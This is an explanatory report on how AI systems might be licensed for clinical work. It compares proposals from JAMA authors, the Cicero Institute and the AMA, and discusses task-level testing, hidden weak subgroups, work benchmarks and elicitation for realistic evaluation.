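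In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), Chan and Chen compared nurse practitioners with physicians, using the near-random assignment of patients to clinicians in 44 emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. On average, nurse practitioners used more resources and got worse results. But clinicians varied more within each profession than between the two, and a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen physician in 38% of pairs. The averages support some caution about letting nurse practitioners practice independently, but a rule based on profession will misjudge many individuals.

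Clinicians with the same privilege can perform very differently. *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death* (Corley, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) examined 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists. The share of screening examinations in which a physician found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Patients of the physicians in the top fifth were about half as likely to develop bowel cancer in the following years as patients of those in the bottom fifth. The study was observational, but the difference is large, and nobody could have learned of it from the physicians' licences or privileges.

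Controlled comparisons of core bundles with itemised lists are hard to find. Research on entrustable activities has mostly examined how supervisors assign the levels and whether they agree, not whether patients do better. So there is good evidence that performance on a single task varies in ways that matter, but much less evidence that dividing permissions more finely fixes the problem. A deployer borrowing from medicine should probably copy Corley's kind of measurement before the forms.

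### What a professional examination assumes

An examination board tests candidates on a sample of tasks and then allows those who pass to do many others. This makes sense if someone who passes can probably do the other tasks and will notice when a case is too difficult. Both assumptions are imperfect but reasonable for people. Most of a physician's tasks rely on the same memory, reading and arithmetic, so a candidate who handles hard cases well is unlikely to be very bad at easy ones. Physicians also spend years under supervision, where colleagues can spot the overconfident ones, and they risk their careers if they take on cases they can't handle.

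The first assumption is much weaker for AI, given the evidence that a system can solve hard problems and fail at easier ones. An examination could miss such a weakness. In the invented clinic, an examination of 200 messages in the usual proportions would include four about kidney dosing. A system that fails seriously on one in five kidney-dosing messages would have a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of answering all four without a serious failure. Even if it failed all four, its overall mark would drop by only two percentage points.

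Requiring a system to match the median human candidate doesn't solve this, because two candidates with the same total score can have very different gaps. Patil and colleagues also warn that a model may pass examination questions and still fail when it has to deal with local protocols, ambiguous accounts from patients or incomplete information. Researchers who test AI on one medical task tend to be more cautious than examination boards are with people. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening*, a pilot study of general-purpose models on retinal images, warns that its results may not apply to other clinical fields or even other kinds of image.

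Ordinary examinations do little to test the second assumption. The US Medical Licensing Examination does not deduct marks for wrong answers, so a candidate who is unsure should guess. A system could therefore score very well without showing that it knows when to stop. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. The predictions were good on familiar kinds of task. The ability partly carried over to new kinds, but the stated probabilities became unreliable there. Those models are long obsolete, and newer ones may be better, but a certifier can't assume that a system has this ability on new tasks, where it matters most.

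A certifier could test whether a system recognizes cases it should refuse by mixing some into the test and counting how often it hands them over. People can fail at this too, like the consultants who relied on GPT-4 and got the wrong answer. But examiners have a century of experience with how physicians are overconfident, and very little with any particular AI system.

### What makes AI easier or harder to trust

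In some ways, an AI system is easier to test for a licence than a person. A physician in training needs patients, and no supervisor can have a trainee repeat the same difficult colonoscopy 100 times with one detail changed each time. A tester can run the equivalent trials on an AI system overnight without putting anyone at risk. A clinic would still have to pay clinicians to grade the answers, but it could examine its system on 1,000 kidney-dosing cases, far more than it could reasonably give a job applicant.

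Copies of an AI system with the same model, instructions and tools are also identical, so a hospital that runs 50 of them can assess them all by testing one, whereas it has to assess each of its 50 gastroenterologists. A correction can also reach every copy at once. But the copies share every weakness. If physicians have different blind spots, one may catch a mistake another made in diagnosing an unusual illness, but a second copy of an AI system is far less likely to catch the first copy's mistake.

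Supervision works less well for AI systems. Patil and colleagues observe that trust in a trainee grows because the trainee learns from supervision and remains morally accountable for the outcome. They argue that an AI system does not learn from a supervisor's correction, is not accountable and may get worse without warning when the developer updates the model. A developer can use corrections to train a later version, but that version needs testing again. A trainee with a good record will usually keep improving, but an AI system's good record under supervision is evidence about one version of the system.

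One proposal keeps the graduated levels but treats them as judgements about a tool that somebody has to recheck. In teaching, it orders the levels by the harm an unreviewed error could do, not by how advanced the technology is. Drafting and formatting text are at the bottom, and helping a committee identify struggling students is near the top. The proposal rules out unreviewed decisions about grades and admissions.

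For clinical work, Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy. They classify each pairing of a task with an action, so the same product can have different levels for different work. Applied to the invented clinic's kidney patients, the levels might look like this:

| Level | Kind of autonomy | Possible use at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
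| A0 | Informational support | Shows the latest kidney results |
| A1 | Advice | Suggests a lower dose to a clinician |
| A2 | Action after human confirmation | Prepares a new prescription for a clinician to approve |
| A3 | Delegated action within limits | Changes the dose within a set range, without approval for each case |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Follows kidney function for months and adjusts treatment |

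The step from A2 to A3 matters most for a licence because at A3 a clinician no longer approves each case. Liu and Liu would record the permissions in an "automation scope of practice" and link them to a safety case, a document setting out the evidence from the actual workplace and the remaining risks. They stress that more autonomy is optional, so the clinic could let its system renew prescriptions at A3 and keep kidney dosing at A1 indefinitely. Nobody has yet shown that different committees would assign the same level to the same task, which Liu and Liu say independent evaluators need to check.

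### The proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine*

The licensing proposal that Bressman and colleagues published in November 2025 responds to a problem with medical device rules. Those rules work best for a narrow tool from one manufacturer, but a generative AI product may combine one company's model, another's fine-tuning and a third's plug-ins. Penn LDI summarises the scheme as having six main elements.

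The first is a set of competency examinations, which the proposal calls AI national board examinations. They would test a system against predefined competencies. For a system with uneven competence, it matters a great deal whether each competency has its own pass mark or all of them count toward a single score.

The next step would be a supervised pilot, the counterpart of a physician's residency, at nationally accredited "implementation centers", health systems with AI expertise. The pilot should expose problems that an examination misses, but a large academic hospital may have different patients and more staff to supervise the system than the small clinic that later buys it.

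The third element is a licence that covers only approved functions and comes with guidance on how a clinician should supervise each one. It is narrower than a physician's licence and more like a supervision agreement.

Fourth, a hospital's AI committee would grant local privileges by choosing among the licensed functions. It would also monitor the hospital's own quality figures, and withdraw one privilege or switch off the whole model if they fell below a threshold. In a later interview with Penn LDI, Bressman still treated it as an open question what local credentialing would mean for these tools.

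The fifth element, re-testing, makes the most use of AI's advantages. Every year, the developer or another responsible party would rerun updated benchmarks for each competence and report clinical performance to the board. Few physicians face reviews this thorough. But yearly testing is infrequent for a product whose model may change several times a year.

The sixth is discipline. Digital boards would receive complaints and could put a system on probation, require a patch or extra guardrails, or suspend or revoke its licence. A public database would list the disciplined models and the plans for correcting them. It would be more open than the national data bank of physicians' disciplinary records, which the public cannot search by name.

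The proposal would also make the supervising clinician and the institution liable when a system has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy, mainly in lower-risk work. This makes some sense because a clinician who reviews a case has a chance to stop an error. But it could also give developers a reason to keep a clinician nominally in charge of work that the system does alone.

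Bressman and colleagues wrote that independent practice by AI "may still be a stretch". Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel went further in *JAMA* in April 2026, in the proposal with the rural clinic. Bergman told Penn LDI that they want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certification would bind the states. Licences would last one or two years. Both teams want a national standard, but Bergman also insists on testing at each site. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system, as evidence that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients.

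### The Cicero Institute's model bill

The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, wants states to issue licenses to AI services and publishes a model bill for legislators to adapt. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) reports that legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026 and that neither passed.

Under the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), the licence belongs to a company, which becomes a new type of healthcare provider. Each licence has a class and a level of autonomy. Class A is for clinical services that a state regulates as the practice of medicine and that do not rely on federal device clearance. Class B is for software that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved, and Class C is for coaching, monitoring and therapy that involve no diagnosis.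 The level depends on how independently the system acts and how urgent the patient's condition is:

| What the AI does | Preventive care | Chronic or non-critical conditions | Critical or time-sensitive conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives information | No licence | No licence | No licence |
| Advises | No licence | No licence | L1 |
| Acts under supervision | No licence, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L2 | L2 |
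| Acts autonomously | L3 | L3 | L3 |

A fourth label, L0, is for exempt services that choose to have a licence, for example to get paid separately.

These categories sort systems by legal basis, independence and urgency, not by how well they perform each task. At the invented clinic, renewing prescriptions, which the system does well, would require an L2 or L3 licence. Advising a patient with stable kidney disease about a dose might require none, as long as the advice informed the patient's or clinician's judgement rather than replacing it. But giving this advice is the clinic's most dangerous task, and a worried patient may follow it directly.

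The bill contains a task-level test. An act falls within a licensed company's scope only if it matches the model's validated specifications and intended use, as submitted to the state, and meets the standard of care for "the specific clinical task". On a strict reading, a company that never validated its model for kidney dosing could not offer that service. But the company writes the submission, and if it described the intended use as "answering patients' messages" and supplied an average failure rate, the state would need to notice that validation for specific tasks was missing.

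New companies start with a provisional licence, normally for two years, though they can apply to convert it to a full licence sooner. During this period, the state may limit where the system is used, for how many patients, and for which diseases and functions. It may also require physicians to review a set number of cases before it relaxes supervision. Trainees gain independence in a similar way. To get a full licence, the company has to show that its system performs at least as well as human benchmarks within its scope. The benchmark is a reasonably prudent provider in the same specialty, which is more relevant to a patient than the median examination score. The company then has to show in annual reports that the system still meets the standard.

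The Cicero Institute bill differs from Bressman and colleagues mainly in who has to prove what. A surgeon who wants a new privilege has to show the hospital evidence of competence. The bill also requires evidence from the applicant, but it presumes that AI services are allowed unless somebody identifies a specific, data-backed safety risk. A general rule that significantly restricts their scope needs six votes from a nine-member advisory board, plus written findings of substantial evidence of a risk and no less restrictive remedy. This works poorly for a system with hidden weak spots, because the regulator may have to find a weakness before it can write a rule against it. The state can still restrict or discipline an individual company without the board's vote.

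Deadlines add to the pressure on the state, which has 90 days to decide on a complete application, or 120 if the application needs a full ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence after swearing that it meets the minimum requirements. That licence lasts at most 90 days, which limits the damage, but a great many patients could use an AI service in that time.

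The bill also requires companies to keep a record of every version of their algorithm for two years, so that an auditor can replay a decision. This would be an improvement on medicine, where nobody can rerun a physician's reasoning. But the requirement does not cover inaccessible components such as another company's general-purpose language model, which makes the decision in many of the systems under discussion.

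### Objections and replies

Some of the opposition is to the word "licence". The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, holds that AI cannot have a physician's licence, according to *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, its November 2026 article on AMA policy. But its October framework for AI agents accepts a narrower kind of permission, which it calls "licensure" and defines in a footnote as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity". The framework's four questions cover which tasks AI may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*). As Nonalgorithmic puts it, the AMA would license a function, while the Cicero Institute would license a provider. Bressman and colleagues are closer to the AMA on this question than their title, *Software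 as a Medical Practitioner*, suggests.

Accountability is a more serious problem. A medical board can question a physician about a decision and end that physician's career. Nonalgorithmic objects that under the Cicero bill, software makes the decisions, the company's medical director is not automatically liable for them, and the state can punish only the company. The Cicero Institute can reply that its bill still gives patients a remedy. The company owes the patient a duty of care and must carry malpractice insurance, with $1 million per incident as an example, although the bill caps some damages during the provisional period. These provisions may compensate an injured patient, but they do not identify who should have prevented the error.

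The JAMA proposal has a similar gap. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same issue, called it a clever thought experiment that might allow oversight to adapt as models grow more complex, but said it would be difficult to define the responsible parties and give regulators enough expertise. The AMA's answer, from October 2026, is to assign responsibility according to each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for the design, health systems for where they use the system, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. The principle is sensible, but three companies that each contributed part of a product could still have long disputes over which of them is responsible.

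Consumer groups worry that supervision will fade. In July, Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organisations asked the Federation of State Medical Boards to press its members to oppose AI prescription renewals until further review, after Utah went ahead with a pilot against its medical board's wishes. They point out that in several pilots physicians review only the first cases before the AI acts alone, and that busy clinicians may approve whatever it recommends. The comparison with medical residency, where supervision also decreases as evidence accumulates, only partly answers these concerns, because a resident keeps learning and stays accountable, while an update can replace an AI system with a slightly different one.

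Public Citizen also objects that the evidence so far consists largely of simulations, company papers and internal comparisons in settings unlike those where the tools now operate. Supporters of licensing answer that supervised use produces better evidence and that waiting does harm. Bergman told Penn LDI that only autonomous systems would add enough capacity, because helping existing clinicians work faster can't make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. The Cicero Institute also calls provider shortages a present harm. Public Citizen agrees that the shortages are serious but denies that they justify weaker safeguards. Both sides could accept a pilot if an independent evaluator measured the results on similar patients and published them. The Cicero bill permits outside accreditation but does not require it.

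Test results cannot settle some objections. In the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, Philip Bernard, who chairs an AI committee at the association, said that replacing physicians' decisions with autonomous agents would break down the relationship between patient and physician. Someone who holds that view could accept that a system makes fewer errors and still oppose licensing it.

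Groups also disagree about who should set the standard. Public Citizen wants technology offices to defer to medical boards on clinical practice. The Cicero Institute suspects the boards of protecting physicians' incomes, and its bill would stop them from restricting reliance on licensed AI services. Nonalgorithmic replies that the bill's damages cap and two-thirds rule serve AI companies' economic interests just as plainly. Physicians stand to lose work to AI companies, so neither group should set the standard alone.

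State medical boards are now preparing their own position. The FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* describes a workgroup that will recommend rules for AI in medical practice, especially for tools that work with little or no direct physician supervision. Landi (2026) reports in *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* that in December 2026 the federation called for tighter oversight and accountability for tools that diagnose conditions or renew prescriptions. Its delegates expect to vote on guidance in April 2027, according to *美國醫學會攜手監管機構 啟動醫療AI法律責任與執照規範改制* (葉, 2026).

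According to the same Taiwanese news report, John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, distinguished between automating medical tasks and automating the practice of medicine. This distinction may be the hardest objection to licensing AI task by task. Public Citizen argues that even a prescription renewal can require judging whether the patient's condition has changed, a laboratory test is overdue, side effects have appeared or a new drug interacts with the old one. If a patient asks the invented clinic for a refill and mentions swollen ankles, the message may no longer be a routine renewal, and noticing that is part of a physician's skill. A licence for renewals therefore depends on a good definition of a renewal, and a person or system has to apply that definition to every message that arrives.

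## Dividing a role into tasks that can be tested

The clinic needs a working definition of every task type in the role, not only renewals, so that a tester can collect examples of each. Few employers have such definitions, because experienced staff can usually work out who handles what without them.

### Where the list comes from

Many studies of AI and jobs start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) counts 19,281 O\*NET tasks across nearly 900 occupations. The database also contains survey ratings of how often workers do each task and how important it is, so a deployer can use it to write a first draft of both the task list and the task mix in an afternoon.

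Many of the tasks are too broad to test, though. Dominski and colleagues give the example of tax preparers, for whom preparing "simple to complex tax returns" is a single task. It includes gathering the client's documents, calculating taxable income, entering the data, checking the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission. A system could be excellent at the arithmetic but bad at noticing a missing document. Dominski and colleagues had a language model split each O\*NET task into three to six subtasks and estimate each one's share of the time, which produced 99,157 subtasks. They wanted to compare occupations, so they mainly needed the split to be consistent. A certifier also needs it to match the work done in a particular workplace, and a language model's general description of that work is poor evidence that it does.

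Interviews get closer to the work, but experts leave out a lot when they describe what they do. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014) recorded three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open a patient's airway. On average, the surgeons omitted 73% of the decisions it involves. In later interviews, they described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% once the interviewer probed for what they had skipped. The sample is tiny, but the problem is familiar to anyone who has tried to write down how they do their job. An interviewer at the clinic should therefore ask a nurse to go through last week's difficult messages one by one, and then watch her work for a day. She may check the patient's latest blood results before every renewal without thinking to mention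 it.

The clinic's message log shows what patients ask and how often. Two staff members could each label the same few hundred messages by task, and where their labels differed, the task definitions would probably need work. The log misses anything that happens elsewhere, such as a quick question to the pharmacist in the corridor. It also dates from when replies took two days, and patients may ask different things when replies take ten seconds. The log is still the best source for the mix of tasks, but interviews and observation are better for finding hidden steps and rare cases.

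### What makes a good division

An AI system should fail at similar rates across the cases in a task type. If a recognisable group of those cases would warrant a different certification decision from the rest, the clinic should make it a separate task type.

Someone must also be able to assign a case to its type before the system attempts it. A type defined as "messages the system gets wrong" would be uniform but useless, because nobody could sort messages into it in advance. Kidney-dosing messages are hard to sort because a patient who asks for more of her usual tablets may not mention her kidneys, and only her record shows that the dose is now too high. Suppose the clinic sorted messages by their wording alone and a quarter of the kidney-dosing messages ended up among the renewals. In 100,000 messages, 500 would be misplaced this way, and they would produce about 100 serious failures, as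 many as all 50,000 genuine renewals. The failure rate for messages labelled as renewals would double to 0.4%. Renewals would still pass the 1% limit, but with 100 failures that the clinic thought it had excluded. A tester should therefore sample messages as the clinic's sorting rule labels them, not as an expert would label them afterwards.

Finally, the list has to cover the work. The clinic can check this by labelling a fresh sample of messages from the log and counting those that fit no task on the list. First drafts tend to have gaps. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) started with a list of 98 tasks for testing language models in medicine. After 29 clinicians reviewed the list and made 107 comments, the final version had 121 tasks.

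Finer divisions are more uniform, but it is harder to sort cases into them and they take more work to test. Kidney dosing makes up 2% of the clinic's messages, so finding 300 real examples would mean going through about 15,000 messages. A split is worth this work only if it could change what the clinic lets the system do.

### How a broad category hides a weak spot

Suppose the clinic had put everything about drugs into one task type called "medication questions":

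| Task type | Messages | Serious failures | Failure rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Renewing prescriptions | 50,000 | 100 | 0.2% |
| Checking drug interactions | 8,000 | 160 | 2% |
| Adjusting doses for kidney disease | 2,000 | 400 | 20% |
| All medication questions | 60,000 | 660 | 1.1% |

At 1.1%, the category seems to fail only narrowly. A strict clinic would refuse the whole category and lose 50,000 renewals that the system handles well. A more lenient clinic might ask the developer for a small improvement. If the developer then halved the failure rate on drug interactions, the category's overall rate would drop to 0.97% and it would pass, even though the system would still fail seriously on one in five kidney-dosing messages.

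Machine-learning researchers call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a model for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. Chest drains treat collapsed lungs, so the model was worse at detecting the condition in patients who had not yet been treated.

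They describe three ways to find such subgroups. One is to ask experts beforehand which subgroups might matter and label them in the test data. A pharmacist would name kidney function immediately, so this is the easiest option for the clinic. But this method only finds weaknesses that make sense to a person, and an AI system may have others.

Another method is to read the failures for what they have in common. If the clinic tested 3,000 medication messages in their usual proportions, it would expect about 33 serious failures. About 20 would come from the 100 kidney-dosing messages, so 3% of the messages would produce 61% of the failures, and a careful reader should notice. With only 300 messages, the clinic would expect about three failures, two of them on kidney-dosing messages, and could easily miss the pattern.

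The remaining option is to have an algorithm search for the weak subgroups. It turns each case into a list of numbers, so that similar cases lie close together, and then looks for clusters with unusually many failures. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested this on models with 1,235 known weak subgroups, using images and medical time series. The method found 36% of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Current language models could read every failed reply and suggest what the failures share, which may work better. But a search that finds no weak subgroups is still only weak evidence that none exist. At the clinic, an algorithm given only the messages would probably miss many of the kidney patients, because the relevant fact is in their records.

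Anyone who searches hundreds of subgroups will also find some where the system appears to do badly just by chance. The clinic should retest the system on new messages from any such subgroup before barring it from that work.

Grouping failures by their cause helps researchers decide what to fix in a model. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI on professional work, sorted the reasons experts gave for preferring a human's work to a model's. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while three rival models lost most often because they had not followed the instructions. A prompt that, among other things, made GPT-5 check its own files raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. But a clinic can't arrange for a nurse to handle the "replies with formatting errors", because it doesn't know in advance which replies those will be.

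### Three ways to sample work

GDPval, MedHELM and the Remote Labor Index all test AI on realistic work, but they divide the work differently.

For GDPval, OpenAI asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn work they had done into tasks. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each requires a product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the model's product with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. According to EconoTimes (October 2026), OpenAI reported no GDPval score for the later GPT-6 Astra.

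A deployer can't read 84.9% as a success rate. When experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, they most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 3% of the losses catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. That 3% matters far more to a clinic than the win rate does. The subset also has only five tasks per occupation, which is enough to compare models across the economy but too few to certify one for nursing.

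GDPval scores may only weakly predict which departments of a company will find a model useful. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) found that business use of its best models grew faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. But the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), and with so few departments it could be due to chance.

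MedHELM covers a single field in more detail. Its 121 tasks fall into 22 subcategories and five broad categories, and 35 benchmarks test at least part of every subcategory. Some have answer keys, and for the others a jury of three language models grades the replies against a rubric. Bedi and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, with these average scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

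| Category | Lowest to highest model |
|---|---:|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.61–0.76 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest overall average, 0.77. Current models would probably do much better, but the pattern is a good example of jaggedness, since few people would guess that administration was the hardest category.

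A clinic that wants to automate its patient messages could be misled by the scores for patient communication, which are the best in the table. A reply about kidney doses depends on calculating medical values from patients' notes, and the models did worse on a benchmark that required this. The clinicians in the study matched 96.7% of the subcategories to the right category, which shows that the categories have clear names but not that the tasks inside them are equally hard for a model. Because 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, testing could easily miss a weakness within one of them.

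*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses much larger units. It collects 240 whole projects, mostly bought from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9. The researchers used the categories of the freelance platform Upwork because O\*NET describes long-term occupations. Human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The researchers had tried detailed checklists for each project, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

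The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| | GDPval | MedHELM | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One work product | One medical question or document | One freelance project |
| Size | 1,320 tasks | 35 benchmarks | 240 projects |
| Standard | As good as an expert's product | Correct answer or rubric score | A client would accept it |
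| Best score | 47.6% in 2025, 84.9% in April 2026 | 0.77 in May 2025 | 2.5% in October 2025, 41.3% in November 2026 |

In autumn 2025, the best AI systems could therefore match a professional on nearly half of the tasks in GDPval and almost none of those in the Remote Labor Index. Task size probably explains part of this gap. Within GDPval, models did best on tasks that took a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The Remote Labor Index also includes far more design, audio and video work, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of task size.

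A deployer should test the unit of work it intends to hand over. If the clinic's system answers one message at a time and a nurse handles everything else, testing single messages makes sense. If the system will manage a patient's prescriptions for a year, the clinic needs to test it on whole patient histories, because good scores on single messages would be much weaker evidence that it can do that job.

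### What a task list leaves out

Much of a job is working out what to do next. GDPval mostly doesn't test this, because each prompt explains the task in full. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context.

Newer models still have trouble with work that requires them to gather context for themselves. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on tasks of this kind that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against Epoch's grading criteria. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models, including the newer Fable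 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch is one small employer with unusual work, and its scores aren't on the same scale as GDPval's. But a clinic should expect a similar gap between answering a well-defined message and running an inbox. It could test for this by giving the system a morning's unsorted messages and scoring which ones it deals with first, what it looks up and what it overlooks.

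Task lists also leave out the links between tasks. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten independent steps without error only about 60% of the time. Tests of single steps also tend to start from correct information, but in real use a system may correctly calculate a dose from a misread laboratory result. Some benchmarks now test linked work directly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added to its index a benchmark that simulates projects lasting several weeks, with many connected tasks and thousands of files.

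Rare and unlisted work is harder to deal with. Suppose one message in 20,000 comes from a patient who has taken an overdose. A log of 10,000 messages would have a 61% chance of containing no such message, so a task list based on that log would probably leave it out. Over 100,000 messages, the system would receive about five. An experienced nurse would remember such a message for years, which is one reason to interview her as well as read the log. Mazeika and colleagues had a similar problem with freelance work, so they looked for projects outside Upwork's categories. They added 7 by commissioning work and buying samples, and 33 by contacting people whose work they had found online.

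Some work is missing from task lists because it is difficult to test. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require physical labour, interaction with people or a long wait for results, and GDPval leaves out physical work and communication between people. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, points out that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. A certifier can't fix this by listing more tasks, but it can state what it did not test and exclude that work from the licence.

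### A requirement profile for one task

Once a task is on the list, the certifier has to specify what counts as doing it properly. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) proposes a standard document for this in healthcare robotics, called a task requirement profile. It defines the task, the abilities required, which of those abilities are critical for safety, what evidence would demonstrate them, and the conditions under which a robot may do the task. The profile doesn't refer to any particular robot, so a hospital could judge every supplier's robot against it.

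Their worked example is moving a patient between a bed and a wheelchair. It applies to patients who weigh 40 to 120 kg and can signal consent, on a floor that isn't slippery, with the wheelchair no more than 1.5 metres away. It excludes patients who have unstable vital signs or are in acute pain, and transfers with a hoist would need a separate profile. Staff can check all of this before the robot starts, so they can tell whether a transfer is within the scope. The profile then sets six requirements:

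| Requirement | What the robot must do | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Force and grip | React within 200 milliseconds if the force is more than 15% off plan | 20 transfers |
| Fall detection | Start supporting the patient within 150 milliseconds of a dangerous tilt | 15 simulated events |
| Distress | Pause within half a second and recognise at least 95% of test signals | 30 scenarios |
| Positioning | Finish within 50 mm and 5 degrees of the target | 20 transfers |
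| Consent | Ask before starting and at every stage, and stop if the answer is unclear | 25 interactions |
| Dignity | Not certified | Staff supervise every transfer |

A robot has to meet all five certified requirements. A hypothetical "System X" that does well on four but does not meet the fall detection requirement fails.

Eide and Holt treat dignity differently because assessors may not agree on it. They measure agreement with kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For safety-critical abilities, they require the bottom of the margin of error to be at least 0.8. For dignity, they give a kappa of 0.58, with a margin of error that extends down to 0.41, though they present this figure as a supposition in one place and a pilot result in another. They would have the care home write down its policies, supervise every transfer and provide a way to report concerns,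 rather than drop dignity or give it an unreliable score. The clinic could do the same for the tone of replies to frightened patients if its nurses couldn't agree on which replies were kind enough.

CRAB-H is a draft from Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems, and nobody has tested a robot against the profile. Eide and Holt say that the accident records behind their list of abilities aren't public yet and that they still need a full study of whether assessors agree. The minimum evidence is also weak because, as they acknowledge, 20 transfers without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%. A robot that passes 20 transfers with patients of average weight might do much worse with someone who weighs 115 kg, so a certifier would have to compare its results with patients across the whole weight range before treating wheelchair transfer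 as a single task type.

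## Getting test results that hold in actual use

Once a clinic has settled its task types, it has to decide how to set the system up for the test. The same model can pass or fail on the same messages depending on its instructions, the records it can open and how long it reasons before answering. The purpose of the test determines how much effort a tester should put into elicitation, the search for the best setup.

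### The most a system can do, and what it will do reliably

In a danger assessment, testers look for the most a model can do. If a government tests whether a model could help with a cyberattack, a weak prompt understates the danger, because an attacker may have a better one. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists ways to improve a model's performance. Testers can write prompts that break a task into parts, add tools such as a command line or internet access, keep the best of several attempts, or run the model inside a scaffold, software that leads it through repeated steps.

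Licensing a system requires knowing what it will reliably do in the configuration the deployer will use. Keeping the best of ten attempts is fair when assessing danger, since an attacker can discard nine failures, but a patient gets only one reply. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments' AI testing bodies, allows for both kinds of assessment. For typical performance, it advises evaluators to make sure their results reflect how the model would perform in practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU's code of practice for developers requires elicitation to match both the abilities of potential misusers and the context in which the developer expects people to use the model.

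Testers can make a system look worse or better than it would be in actual use. Suppose someone at the invented clinic pastes 100 kidney-dosing messages into the system without connecting it to the patients' records, and it fails seriously on 60. Most of the patients never mentioned their kidney function, so the result mainly reflects the system's lack of access to the records. Then an engineer from the developer rewrites each message, adds the latest kidney result and asks for the calculation step by step, and the system fails on 2. With the records connected and the patients' own wording, as in actual use, it fails on 20.

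The decision to license the system as it stands should rest only on the last figure, because the clinic can't rely on patients to write like engineers. The engineer's result is still useful for deciding what to build. If the clinic's software could automatically add the kidney result and the engineer's instructions to every message, the clinic could test that setup and license it instead.

### What prompts, tools and training add

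Early research suggested that elicitation could greatly improve a model's results. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed published techniques including tools, prompting, scaffolds and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. It compared them by estimating how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same gain. Most techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The review ran no new experiments, and its benchmarks are old, but it explains why testers stopped trusting a model's first answer.

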